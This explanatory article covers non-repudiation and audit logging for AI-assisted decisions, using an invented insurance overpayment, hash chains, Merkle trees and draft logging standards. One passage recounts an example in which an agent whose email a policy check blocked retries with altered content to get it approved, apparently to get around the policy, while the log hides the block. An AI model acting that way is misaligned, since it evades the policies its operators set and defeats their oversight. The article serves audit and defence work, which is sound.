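# Non-repudiation and auditability in software that uses AI: logs, schema-validated outputs and human review

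## What has to be provable when a decision is disputed

Non-repudiation means that a party cannot credibly deny an action, because evidence that others can check ties the party to it. Auditability means that someone who was not present can check from records what happened and whether it met a stated rule. Both ideas are older than current AI, but they have become harder to satisfy since organisations began putting language models, programs that generate text, inside software that reads documents and triggers payments. When a decision made with such software goes wrong, the evidence usually comes from logs, automatic checks on the form of the model's output, and a person's recorded approval.

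### A disputed insurance payment

In this invented case, a traveller whose trip fell through writes to her insurer to claim 1,480 euros. The insurer processes such letters with an outside vendor's software, which uses a language model to extract the amount. The model swaps two digits and outputs 1,840. The software checks the form of the output, finds no error and shows the proposed payment to a claims handler. The handler clicks "approve", and the insurer pays 1,840 euros.

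Months later, someone notices the extra 360 euros. The insurer says it never authorised anyone to pay more than the traveller had asked for. The handler remembers approving a claim that looked in order, but denies having seen the two figures side by side. The vendor says its software only proposed a payment, in valid form, and a person accepted it. All three may be sincere, and their accounts do not contradict each other, which is part of what makes the dispute difficult.

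A language model takes text, or in many systems an image of a page, as input and produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and the surrounding software picks one, often partly at random. Nothing in this process guarantees that a figure in the output matches the figure in the letter.

On its own, a model can only produce text. The harness is the code that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. A tool call is output that names a function, here one that pays a claim, and gives the values to pass to it. Engineers call the system an agent when the model's output also determines which step comes next. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology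 (NIST), describes agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. The insurer's software is a simple example, with one letter and one proposed payment.

Harnesses commonly require tool calls in JSON, a plain-text notation of named fields and values. The proposal for the traveller's claim might contain `{"amount": 1840, "currency": "EUR"}`. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values that an output must have. If the insurer's schema requires a number between 0 and 5,000 and a currency code from a short list, 1840 passes, and so would 1480. Engineers call such an output schema-valid, a term that describes only its form. The harness then stops at a review gate, where the software waits for a person to approve, change or reject the proposed action. A working gate ensures that someone responded, but not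 that they would notice a wrong figure. Whether reviewers notice wrong figures can be measured separately.

### What the record would have to settle

Suppose the log holds a single line about the approval, with a time, the handler's user ID, the claim number and the word "approve". That line leaves most of the dispute where it was. The parties would need evidence on each of these points:

1. Who or what acted. The model produced the figure, the harness sent the payment order, and the click came from the handler's account. A colleague at an unlocked computer could have used the same account.
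2. What exactly happened. The bank statement establishes that 1,840 euros went out. It is no help in finding out whether the wrong figure came from the model, from a bad scan, or from a later step in the harness.
3. On whose authority. The insurer is the principal here, the party on whose authority the system acts. It may have allowed handlers to approve only up to the claimed amount, and the handler may have meant to approve "the claim" rather than this sum.
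4. What the approver saw. A screen with 1,840 beside an image of the letter gives the handler a chance to catch the error. A screen with 1,840 alone does not.
5. Whether anyone has changed the log. The vendor's software wrote it, and the vendor now has an interest in its contents.
6. Whether anything is missing. The handler may have rejected a first proposal, after which the harness tried again. If the log lacks the rejection, every remaining entry can be genuine and the history still misleading.

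*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the last possibility. A policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent retries with altered content, and a person approves the second attempt. The record contains only an earlier query of customer data and the email that was sent. Because the record omits the block, the retry and the approval, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent acted normally or tried to get around the policy.

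### What non-repudiation means

NIST's glossary lists eleven definitions of *non-repudiation*, some of them nearly identical, and NIST warns that none of the glossary's entries is an "official" or "preferred" definition. Two of the eleven lead to different results in the insurance case. Under the definition from FIPS 186-5, the federal standard for digital signatures, non-repudiation means that a third party can verify that data are intact and came from the holder of a particular private key. SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, defines it as protection against an individual who falsely denies an action, such as approving information. A signature on the payment order could satisfy the first definition, but to satisfy the second, someone must still connect the key to the handler and the signature to an act of approval.

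ISO/IEC's *Information security* (2020), the first part of the international standard on non-repudiation, defines the two pieces of cryptography that the signature needs. The first is a hash function, which turns data of variable length into a string of fixed length, the hash. The standard requires that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the data. A hash chain extends this to a whole log by including in each entry the hash of the one before. The second is a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature with a private key that only the signer can use, and anyone who has the matching public key can check where the data came from and whether they have changed.

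Non-repudiation differs from authentication, the check that a user or a message is what it claims to be, because it requires a key that only one party holds. Suppose the insurer and the vendor shared a secret key and used it to compute a check value for every message. The insurer could be confident that a message with a correct value came from the vendor, because only the two of them hold the key and the insurer knows what it sent itself. But a court could not rule out that the insurer had computed the value. For evidence based on a shared key, ISO/IEC has a trusted third party construct and verify the value with a key that neither side holds. In general, according to IEEE's *Non-repudiation*, the evidence has to convince someone who was absent when the action occurred and who trusts neither party.

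Standards differ on how strong the evidence must be. NIST's control AU-10, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation*, calls for "irrefutable evidence" of an action. ISO/IEC sets a more modest goal for a non-repudiation service, which is to produce, keep and verify evidence about a claimed event so that parties can resolve a dispute over whether it occurred. A note to its definition of evidence adds that evidence does not necessarily prove the truth of something, though it can contribute to a proof. The standard leaves the arbitration of disputes outside its scope and states that non-repudiation is possible only within a clearly defined security policy and legal environment. The ISO/IEC view is more useful here, because cryptography can give an adjudicator good evidence that a key signed "1,840", but the adjudicator still has to decide what follows.

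The same standard divides non-repudiation by what a party might deny. Non-repudiation of origin guards against a sender who denies having created and sent a message, and non-repudiation of delivery guards against a recipient who denies having received it. The handler's defence falls under non-repudiation of knowledge, which guards against a recipient who falsely denies having taken notice of a message's content. The standard's first part applies its mechanisms to origin, delivery, submission and transport, and lists knowledge only among additional services. This is probably because a system can keep an exact copy of what it displayed, but no signature can prove that the handler read it.

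### Integrity, auditability and accountability

Several related terms come up in the same disputes, and people can easily mistake a vendor's assurance about one for an assurance about another. The table shows what each would contribute in the insurance case.

| Property | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Someone logged in with the handler's credentials | Whether the handler was that person, and what the person then approved |
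| Integrity | Nobody has changed the log entries since the harness wrote them | Whether the entries were accurate to begin with |
| Completeness | Every event that should be in the log is in it | Whether each entry is accurate |
| Non-repudiation | The handler cannot credibly deny approving 1,840 euros | Whether the approval broke a rule |
| Auditability | An outsider can reconstruct the steps and test them against the insurer's rules | The outcome of that test |
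| Accountability | The outsider can determine whether a rule was broken and which party answers for it | Legal liability |

Integrity is the property people most often overrate. According to a course text from Tampere University, a log may protect its stored entries even if someone manipulated them before they were recorded. In the insurance case, the wrong amount is logged in good faith, and the signature then protects it as well as it would have protected the right one. Completeness also needs its own evidence. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that checking a signed log authenticates its entries but cannot reveal an event that the log's author never recorded.

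Auditability depends more on recording the right fields than on recording many entries. Nian and colleagues write the result of a sound audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the ruling on whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record. If evidence for any of the five is missing, the audit is incomplete or untrustworthy. They also prove that if a policy depends on a field that is missing from every recorded step relevant to that policy, the only correct ruling is "undecidable".

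For example, the insurer might require a handler to have the letter on screen when approving a payment. If the log doesn't record what the screen displayed, nobody can establish from it whether the approval met this rule, however many other events it contains. The log would give the insurer no basis for reporting either a violation or compliance.

Accountability has a narrow and a broad sense. NIST uses the narrow one, in which a system's operators can trace an action uniquely to the entity that performed it. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, which arc42 quotes, likewise treats accountability as a capability of a software product. Nian and colleagues use the broad one, in which an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. The broad sense fits the dispute better, because tracing alone correctly attributes the figure to the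 model, the click to the handler's account and the transfer to the harness, without settling who is responsible. Nian and colleagues expect responsibility in deployed systems to run along a chain from a user through an agent and its tools to an outside service, possibly with a human approval on the way. Auditability makes that chain recoverable. How the law then divides the 360 euros among the parties is a further question, which Zhao keeps apart from any verdict on the records.

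### Persons, fixed programs and probabilistic components

The older rules for audit records work best when each actor is either a person or a deterministic program. NIST's *Audit Trails*, a chapter in the original edition of its computer security handbook, recommends that an event record specify when the event occurred, the user ID, the program or command that started it, and the result. According to the chapter, an analyst can often use such records to tell whether an operator made a mistake, in which case the system may have performed exactly as instructed, or the system created the error, for instance because of poorly tested replacement code.

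Financial auditors make a similar distinction. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of US companies' internal controls over financial reporting, states that internal control is subject to lapses in judgment because it involves human diligence. It treats fully automated controls as generally free from breakdowns due to human failure, so it permits a strategy called benchmarking. The auditor tests an automated control once to set a baseline. In a later year, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating those tests, if it has not changed and the controls over program changes, access and computer operations remain effective. The standard adds that an automated control may depend on its data, such as the table of rates used to calculate interest.

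A language model fits badly on either side of this line because it is automated but still makes occasional errors. The insurer's model may have extracted the right amount from thousands of earlier letters and still have got this one wrong, even though nobody changed the code. Where the software picks among likely outputs by chance, the same letter might yield 1,480 on a second attempt. Last year's test therefore supports an estimate of how often the model errs on similar letters, but not the conclusion that this particular extraction was correct.

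The contrast is easy to overstate, because ordinary programs have bugs too, and text-recognition software misread figures long before language models existed. But a bug in a fixed program normally has a location, and once an engineer finds it, it explains every case it affected. For the transposed digits there may be no faulty line to find, and "operator error" is hardly a fair description of a click on a screen that may not have included the letter. The four fields of the old event record are too few for the same reason. A user ID, a command and a result were informative when the command determined the result. When a model sits between the command and the result, an auditor also needs the input, the model version and the output as it stood before anyone approved it.

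Agents widen the gap because their actions are hard to foresee. AU-10 can apply to software, since it covers an individual "or process acting on behalf of an individual", but this assumes that someone can identify the individual and say what they authorized. Booth and colleagues treat this as unsolved, asking how to hold an agent to least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment what actions it will need to take, and how to ensure non-repudiation for those actions and tie them to human authorization. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on the feedback. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the comments and still invites more on its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whose title now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence",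 where the paper used "AI".

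## What to record at each step of an AI-assisted decision

To find the step at which 1,480 euros became 1,840, an auditor needs an event record (a log entry describing one step) for every point where the figure could have changed or someone could have stopped it. The harness has to write these records as it runs, because some of their contents, such as the exact text sent to the model, may not exist anywhere after the call ends.

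### From the letter to the payment

In the insurer's software, a single claim would need records of the following:

1. Input. The harness stores a hash of the letter's file and the time it arrived. Many systems also retrieve other documents and add them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. If the software adds the traveller's policy terms, it needs a hash of those too. The insurer may revise the terms later, and an auditor would then be reading a text that the model never had.
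2. Versions. The record identifies the model, the prompt template and the tool schemas, which describe the functions the model may call. Zhao would also record the version of the approval gate and of the execution policy, so that someone can check whether the system that ran was the one the operator documented.
3. Raw output. Harnesses often repair a model's output before using it, for example by closing a missing bracket or converting a number. Some letters write the amount as 1.480,00, and a careless conversion would turn that into 1.48. If the log holds only the repaired value, nobody can tell the model's errors from the converter's.
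4. Check results. Each check needs an entry with its version, the value it examined and the result. This applies to passes as well, since an auditor could not otherwise tell a check that passed from one that never ran.
5. Refusals and retries. A model may decline to answer, or its output may fail a check, and the harness then commonly asks again. Every attempt gets its own numbered record, including attempts whose output the harness threw away.
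6. Approval. The record holds the handler's account, the time, the values the handler approved and a hash of what the screen displayed.
7. Effect. The harness stores the payment order as sent and the reference number that the bank returned. With that number an auditor can find the transfer in the bank's own records.

All these records must share one correlation identifier, which the harness creates when the letter arrives and copies into every later entry. Matching records by time is unreliable when the software handles many claims at once. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's record of an email has no correlation identifier and lists no permission for the message, and a storage migration has destroyed the permission server's log for that hour. Zhao concludes that whether the email met the policy is "undecidable".

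For the traveller's claim, the record of the model call might look like this, with the hash shortened:

```json
{
  "record_id": "r-000318",
  "correlation_id": "claim-7731-a",
  "time": "2026-03-11T09:14:07.382Z",
  "event": "model_call",
  "attempt": 1,
  "written_by": "harness 5.2.0",
  "model": "extractor-2026-02-15",
  "prompt_template": "claim-amount v14",
  "tool_schema": "pay_claim v3",
  "inputs": [{"file": "letter-7731.pdf", "sha256": "6b1f...c2"}],
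  "raw_output": "{\"amount\": 1840, \"currency\": \"EUR\"}"
}
```

If this entry is genuine, the wrong figure was already in the model's output, so neither the repair code nor the payment step introduced it. The auditor can open the file with the matching hash to check whether the letter is legible. The entry contains no evidence about the handler's defence, so the auditor also needs the approval record with the same correlation identifier.

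The payment itself needs two records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that requires an entry before any action that moves money, if the EU's AI Act classes the system as high-risk, and expects another entry afterwards. If the harness crashes just after sending the order, the first entry survives, and an auditor knows to look for a transfer. The `record_phase` field marks which of the two an entry is. The component that writes the entry also fills in this field, so it could falsely label a late entry "pre_execution". Readers could also misread the outcome "success", which means permission to proceed in the first entry and completion in the second.

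### How fine the entries should be

An insurer could keep far fewer records than this, or many more. A minimal log would hold only a summary of each session, such as "claim 7731, one payment of 1,840 euros, approved from the handler's account at 9:20". That is enough to reconcile the day's payments with the bank and count the claims each handler approved. It would omit a rejected first proposal, as well as the model's original output if the handler had corrected the figure.

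A log with one entry per tool call lets an auditor follow the order of events, including blocked attempts and retries, and test rules such as "no payment without prior approval". Each entry must include the arguments (the values passed to the tool). Nian and colleagues describe a log that records each database call but omits the query and the returned data, so an auditor could not reconstruct any of the calls.

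One entry per output field is probably the finest useful level of detail. For the amount, the entry could hold the value 1840, the position in the letter from which the model took it, the text at that position, and any later edit by the handler. An auditor could then compare "1,480" with 1840 without searching the letter. The insurer could also count the model's errors separately for amounts, dates and names. Ordinary code should copy the text from the letter, because a model that misreads a figure may also misquote it.

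More detailed log entries take up more disk space and can make logs harder to search. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own operation, once defined a separate event for each chat message. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, long conversations produced too many of these events, which were hard to search and match up, and this was the practical reason for a redesign. For the insurer, a reasonable compromise would be one entry per tool call, plus field-level entries for the few values that determine the effect, namely the amount, the currency and the receiving account.

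### Measuring whether a log supports an audit

Nian and colleagues offer a more systematic way to look for gaps. They assign one dimension to each of the five parts of their audit verdict and propose two measures per dimension. The last column of the table applies them to the travel claim.

| Dimension | Measures | A failure in the travel claim |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of required fields recoverable for each | The payment request lacks its amount |
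| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases observed; amount of missing structure | A rejected first proposal is absent |
| Policy checkability | Share of policies decidable from the log; time from violation to ruling | No field shows whether the letter was on screen |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain | The log names the harness but not the handler |
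| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; cost of verifying it | The vendor can edit entries unnoticed |

The integrity levels run from no protection (0) through append-only storage (1) and hash chains (2) to signatures (3).

Suppose the claim involved five relevant actions: a look-up of the traveller's policy, a payment request, the handler's rejection, a second request and an approval. A log without the rejection would score 4/5 on the first measure, but an auditor who had only that log would see four actions and could not calculate the score. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases, because their measure alone cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that explicit markers for entering and leaving each phase may help, but they treat the problem as open. Independent records, the subject of a later section,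 are another way to find the missing action.

A system counts as auditable under this framework if its scores reach thresholds that its operator sets. Nian and colleagues give no empirical guidance on where to set them. The framework also covers only rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval", so it excludes a rule against revealing information that could identify a customer.

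As evidence that real systems fall short, Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. Their tool, Agent Audit, reads source code without running it. It produced 617 security findings and classed 269 of them (44%) as critical. Of all the findings, 64% concerned tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan did not count missing log entries or fields. The tool also placed only 134 findings in its highest confidence tier, so 617 is hard to treat as a firm lower bound on the number of real weaknesses.

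The group's runtime experiment with Aegis, another of its tools, bears more directly on the insurer's choice. Aegis intercepts the model's tool calls before they run. It extracts the text from each call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. In a separate test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

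The result makes it hard to argue that recording before execution is too slow. It does not cover the time a claims handler spends on held calls, and it gives little indication of how Aegis would perform against attacks outside the chosen 48. Aegis's records also identify the immediate executor and the session more reliably than the chain of delegation behind them.

Nian and colleagues also tested what an auditor can recover when there is no log. Their method uses a secret key to slightly shift the probabilities with which each agent chooses its words. An auditor who holds the register of keys can later look for these statistical traces in the finished text to estimate which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, the method attributed about 82% to 87% of tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) to the right agent.

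The method did much worse in a test that removed all agent identifiers, where attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. The comparison methods reached at most 4.2%. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the comparison scores are so far below this range that the test was probably stricter than a simple guess. The insurer would gain little from the method anyway, because it has to be in place before the text is written, and identifying who wrote a passage does not show whether a handler approved a payment.

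All three sets of results come from tools the group built itself, and the group has not yet measured all five dimensions on one deployed system. Independent replication would help most with the overhead figure, since that is the one an operator could act on.

### Which fields the current drafts require

An insurer that wants to follow a standard will find several drafts but no finished standard. Two of the main candidates are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. An Internet-Draft lapses after at most six months unless someone renews or replaces it.

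Sharif's format, now in its second version, dates from August 2026 and expires in February 2027. The IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual draft with no IETF stream behind it, so it is one person's proposal. Its twelve mandatory fields cover the record's identifier and time, the agent and its version, the session, the type and details of the action, its outcome, a trust level, two links to the preceding record, and whether the entry came before, during or after the action. The model's identifier is optional. For a tool call, the details must include a hash of the arguments, and the format bans raw input and output from the log.

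The other draft has more institutional support. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how agents can use existing standards to prove their identity and obtain permissions. An IETF working group adopted the text and in September replaced it with a draft called AIMS, short for AI Identity Management System. The July version, which the IETF (2026) hosts, sets out seven things that every audit event must record at a minimum:

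- the authenticated agent
- the user or system for which it acts, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the decision on it
- the time and a correlation identifier
- the risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access and its cause

Zhao, who examined the September version, points out that the seven fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. In the travel case, a log could meet the minimum by recording that the software requested permission to pay a claim and received it, without recording the amount of 1,840 euros. To fill this gap, Munoz's individual draft, *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), proposes a signed record that commits to the exact bytes of the authorised request.

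Engineers use OpenTelemetry's conventions mainly to find faults and measure performance. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommend recording the response's identifier and the name of the model that produced it, but make the chat history opt-in. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have the status "Development", so the fields can still change. The generative-AI conventions have since moved to a separate repository, which TrueFoundry, another vendor, also lists as "Development".

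| | Agent Audit Trail | AIMS | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Individual draft | Working-group draft | In development |
| Model | Optional | Not in the minimum | Recommended |
| Tool arguments | Hash required | Not in the minimum | Opt-in, as part of the chat history |
| Prompt and output text | Banned from the log; hashes optional | Not in the minimum | Opt-in |
| Joining of records | Session and preceding record required | Correlation identifier required | Response identifier recommended |

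An insurer could therefore meet any of the three minimums and still have no readable amount in its log. Zhao's own sample records suggest a better pattern. They give the recipient's address in plain text, because it determines where the email goes, but only a hash of the attachment. The insurer could likewise write out the amount and hash the letter.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is another individual draft. A related IETF session request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, lists a data model for records among the work still to be done. For now, operators would do well to choose fields based on the disputes they expect, and to export them later in whichever format becomes standard.

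### Storage, personal data and deletion

The entries themselves need little storage. Ten 2-kilobyte records per claim would take up 20 gigabytes for a million claims. A 1-megabyte scan of each letter would add a terabyte. Logs of agents can grow much faster, because agent harnesses commonly resend the whole conversation with every model call. If each of 50 calls adds 1,000 tokens, full copies of all the inputs come to nearly 1.3 million tokens for a 50,000-token conversation. Storing each message once and referring to it by its hash avoids this repetition.

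Personal data are the harder problem. The traveller's letter may mention an illness or a death in the family, and a complete log would copy it into a system that engineers search every day. An earlier version of the OpenTelemetry conventions allows software to capture inputs and outputs only if the application turns this on, and cites privacy and data size among its reasons. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. That right conflicts with an append-only log, whose value as evidence depends on nobody being able to remove entries.

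The usual solution is to keep a hash of the letter in the log and the letter itself in a separate store with tighter access, from which the insurer can delete it. Sharif requires this of operators that want to retain raw data. The log can then stay intact after the letter is deleted, and until then anyone with access can check the letter against the hash.

A hash can still reveal the original data. Sharif describes the fingerprint of an action's full content as irreversible, which holds for a long letter but not for short, predictable values. Someone who knew the other arguments of the payment call could hash every amount from 0.00 to 5,000.00 euros, about half a million values, and find the match within seconds. Sharif does tell operators to look for personal data "even in hashed form". A common safeguard is to add a long random value to the data before hashing and store that value with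 the content. Once the insurer deletes the content and the random value, nobody can test guesses against the hash.

Some entries will still contain personal data. For these, Sharif provides a tombstone, a replacement entry that keeps the original's identifier, time and chain links and includes the operator's reason for removing the rest. Because the content has changed, the next entry's hash no longer matches, so the tombstone also carries the original hash and the checking software accepts the break. An operator could misuse this by deleting an embarrassing entry and citing privacy. Requiring a second person to authorise each deletion, and keeping the erasure request that led to it, would make this harder.

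Privacy rules can also weaken the evidence about staff. Sharif recommends recording a pseudonym or a role instead of the name of the person who overrides an agent. If the log records only a role, such as "claims handler", the insurer cannot tell from it which handler overrode the agent. With a pseudonym, the insurer can still identify the employee, provided that it keeps the list matching pseudonyms to employees for as long as it keeps the log.

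The same goes for the letters. Sharif recommends keeping audit records for at least twelve months for high-risk systems and six for others, and the law may set its own periods. If the insurer deletes letters after 90 days and the dispute begins in the seventh month, it has only a hash, and nobody can read the claimed amount from that. If the traveller emailed a PDF and kept it, her copy will produce the same hash, and the insurer can see that she asked for 1,480 euros. If she posted a paper letter, a new scan will produce a different hash even though every word is the same.

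## How hash chains and signatures reveal a changed log

The vendor runs the log for the traveller's claim and would be in a stronger position in the dispute if the log showed that the model had read 1,480 correctly. The error would then seem to have happened later, perhaps when the handler typed over the figure. Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can make that edit in a text editor. A hash chain makes the edit detectable, but only if someone outside the vendor has kept a copy of the right hash.

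### A chain of three entries

The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the entry, `H` is the hash function and `||` joins the values on either side of it end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software starts from a fixed value, `h_0`. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a prototype that uses the word "GENESIS" for this value.

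The table shows three entries from the travel claim. The hashes are invented and only four characters long. SHA-256, the hash function in most of the systems below, produces 32 bytes, which software usually displays as 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after a full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model output, amount 1840 (later edited to 1480) | 4c1a | 71d8 |
| 2 | Approval from the handler's account, amount 1840 | 9e07 | c63f |
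| 3 | Payment order, amount 1840 | b352 | 0ad6 |

Suppose the vendor changes 1840 to 1480 in entry 1 and nothing else. An auditor's software recomputes the hash of entry 1 and gets 71d8, but the log still holds 4c1a, so the check fails at entry 1. If the vendor also replaces 4c1a with 71d8, entry 1 passes. But the hash of entry 2 depends on the hash of entry 1 and now comes to c63f, while the log holds 9e07. The check therefore fails at entry 2, and an auditor who looks only at that entry would miss the change in entry 1.

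If the vendor also replaces the second and third hashes, every check passes. Computing a hash requires no secret, so whoever controls the file can rebuild the chain from the edited entry onwards. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), which describes an open-source library for such logs, lists this as an attack the library cannot detect on its own. At the recording speed Nakrani measured for a log of 100,000 entries, rebuilding the whole chain would take about four seconds.

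The end of a chain is weaker still. In many formats, including Sharif's, each entry stores only the hash of the entry before it, so no later hash covers the last entry. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the edits but missed the one to the final entry. It also did not reveal the deletion of that entry, because the remaining entries form a valid, shorter chain. Sharif recommends ending each session with a closing record that contains the number of entries, which would make a missing end visible. A crash can also leave a session without its closing record, so its absence does not prove tampering.

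### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a fingerprint of the whole log at one moment, held by a party that does not run the log. In a hash chain, the newest hash can be this fingerprint because it depends on every earlier entry. Suppose the vendor's software sent the newest hash, b352, to the insurer on the night of the payment. When the dispute begins, the insurer recomputes the chain up to entry 3. The rewritten log gives 0ad6 instead of b352, and the vendor has no practical way to find different entries that give b352.

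The vendor can still rewrite, without detection, anything it recorded after the latest checkpoint. If it sends a checkpoint every midnight and notices the wrong payment at 9:30 in the morning, it has more than fourteen hours to edit the log. More frequent checkpoints shorten this window. At one entry per second, a checkpoint every 100 entries limits it to about 100 seconds.

Someone also has to check the checkpoints, because an operator who knows that nobody will check a particular one is free to tamper with the entries it covers (Crosby and Wallach, 2009, *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*). Crosby and Wallach also describe forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log. The operator could give the insurer checkpoints from one version and a regulator checkpoints from the other. Each version would pass its own checks, so the two recipients would discover the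 fork only by comparing their checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach therefore have recipients pass checkpoints on to each other or have the operator publish them. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, all ten forks were detectable against published checkpoints, but none was detectable from the log alone.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward when a dispute concerns one entry, because the vendor has to hand over every entry between the handler's approval and a checkpoint to link the two, including entries about other customers. Crosby and Wallach calculate that for a random entry in a log of 80 million, a chain would require 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes.

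A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until a single hash, the root, remains. The root serves as the checkpoint. With the bank's reference number as a fourth entry, the tree for the travel claim would be:

```
a = H(0 || e_1)    b = H(0 || e_2)    c = H(0 || e_3)    d = H(0 || e_4)
ab = H(1 || a || b)                   cd = H(1 || c || d)
root = H(1 || ab || cd)
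```

The leading 0 or 1 keeps anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a given entry belongs to the log behind a given root. For the approval, `e_2`, the vendor supplies the entry and the two hashes `a` and `cd`. The insurer hashes the entry to get `b`, combines it with `a` to get `ab`, combines that with `cd`, and compares the result with the root it has on file. It does not see the contents of the other three entries. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries (2 to the power of 20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a proof of about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million entries. Their format needs up to two hashes per level because it includes a path to the newest entry as well as to the requested one.

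A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one without changing it. Suppose the insurer holds the root above and the log has since grown to eight entries. The old root is now the root of the new tree's left half. The vendor supplies one hash, covering entries 5 to 8, and the insurer combines it with the old root. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are the same in both logs, and the insurer can discard the old checkpoint. The proof needs a few more hashes when the log sizes are not powers of two, but it stays short.

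Crosby and Wallach also let each point in the tree carry a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest payment. With such a tree, the vendor could list every logged payment above 1,800 euros and prove that it had left none out. The operator has to choose these summaries when it creates the log, so the method only helps with questions that somebody foresaw.

Adding an entry to a tree takes slightly more work than adding one to a chain. Crosby and Wallach argue that chains lose this advantage as soon as anyone audits the log. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses a tree without a chain for an agent log because a tree's proofs are shorter. Bindschaedler and colleagues use both: they link the entries in a chain and build a tree over each batch of 100.

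### One canonical form for each entry

A hash depends on the exact bytes of an entry, and JSON allows many ways of writing the same data. Most programs treat `{"amount": 1840, "currency": "EUR"}` and `{"currency":"EUR","amount":1840.0}` as equivalent, but their hashes differ. If the vendor moved its log to a database that reorders fields on export, the auditor's check could fail at the first entry even though nobody had changed a figure. After a few false alarms, staff would probably start to ignore failed checks. A vendor that had edited an entry could also blame the failed check on formatting.

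RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, prevents this by defining one permitted form. It removes the optional spaces, sorts the field names and writes each number in a single way, so both examples become `{"amount":1840,"currency":"EUR"}`. Sharif requires this scheme and forbids any other. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording how a person's authority passes to AI agents, also applies it before signing.

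The scheme treats numbers as double-precision floating-point values, which cannot represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion, so long reference numbers should be stored as text. It also leaves text unchanged, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as a letter plus an accent give different hashes, even though they look the same on screen. Bindschaedler and colleagues list number formats, field order and Unicode among their reasons for using CBOR, a binary format with its own deterministic rules.

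Careless encoding can also cause the opposite error, where different records produce the same bytes. If the software joined the amount to the claim number without a separator, 1840 euros for claim 7731 and 18 euros for claim 407731 would both become `18407731`. Both records would have the same hash, so no check based on it could distinguish them.

### Signatures and timestamps

An intruder who changes a signed log can recompute the hashes but cannot produce the signatures without the private key. In Sharif's format, where signatures are optional, the software takes the entry without its signature field, puts it into canonical form, hashes it and signs the hash with the agent's private key. It then adds the signature to the entry, and the next entry's hash covers the whole entry, including the signature.

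Signing the log offers little protection against the vendor, whose harness holds the key. Arslan (2026) states this limit in *Janus*, a system that logs the decision to allow an agent's action before letting the action proceed. Signatures establish who wrote a log, but the key holder could write a second, false log that passes every check. A later section covers the separate question of which person a key represents.

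A signature on the checkpoint is more useful to the insurer. If the vendor had sent b352 in an ordinary email, it could later claim that the insurer had made the value up, but it could not credibly claim that about a checkpoint it had signed. Two parties who distrust each other can therefore protect a log without a neutral third party, unless someone else might suspect them of colluding, as the traveller might if the insurer had underpaid her.

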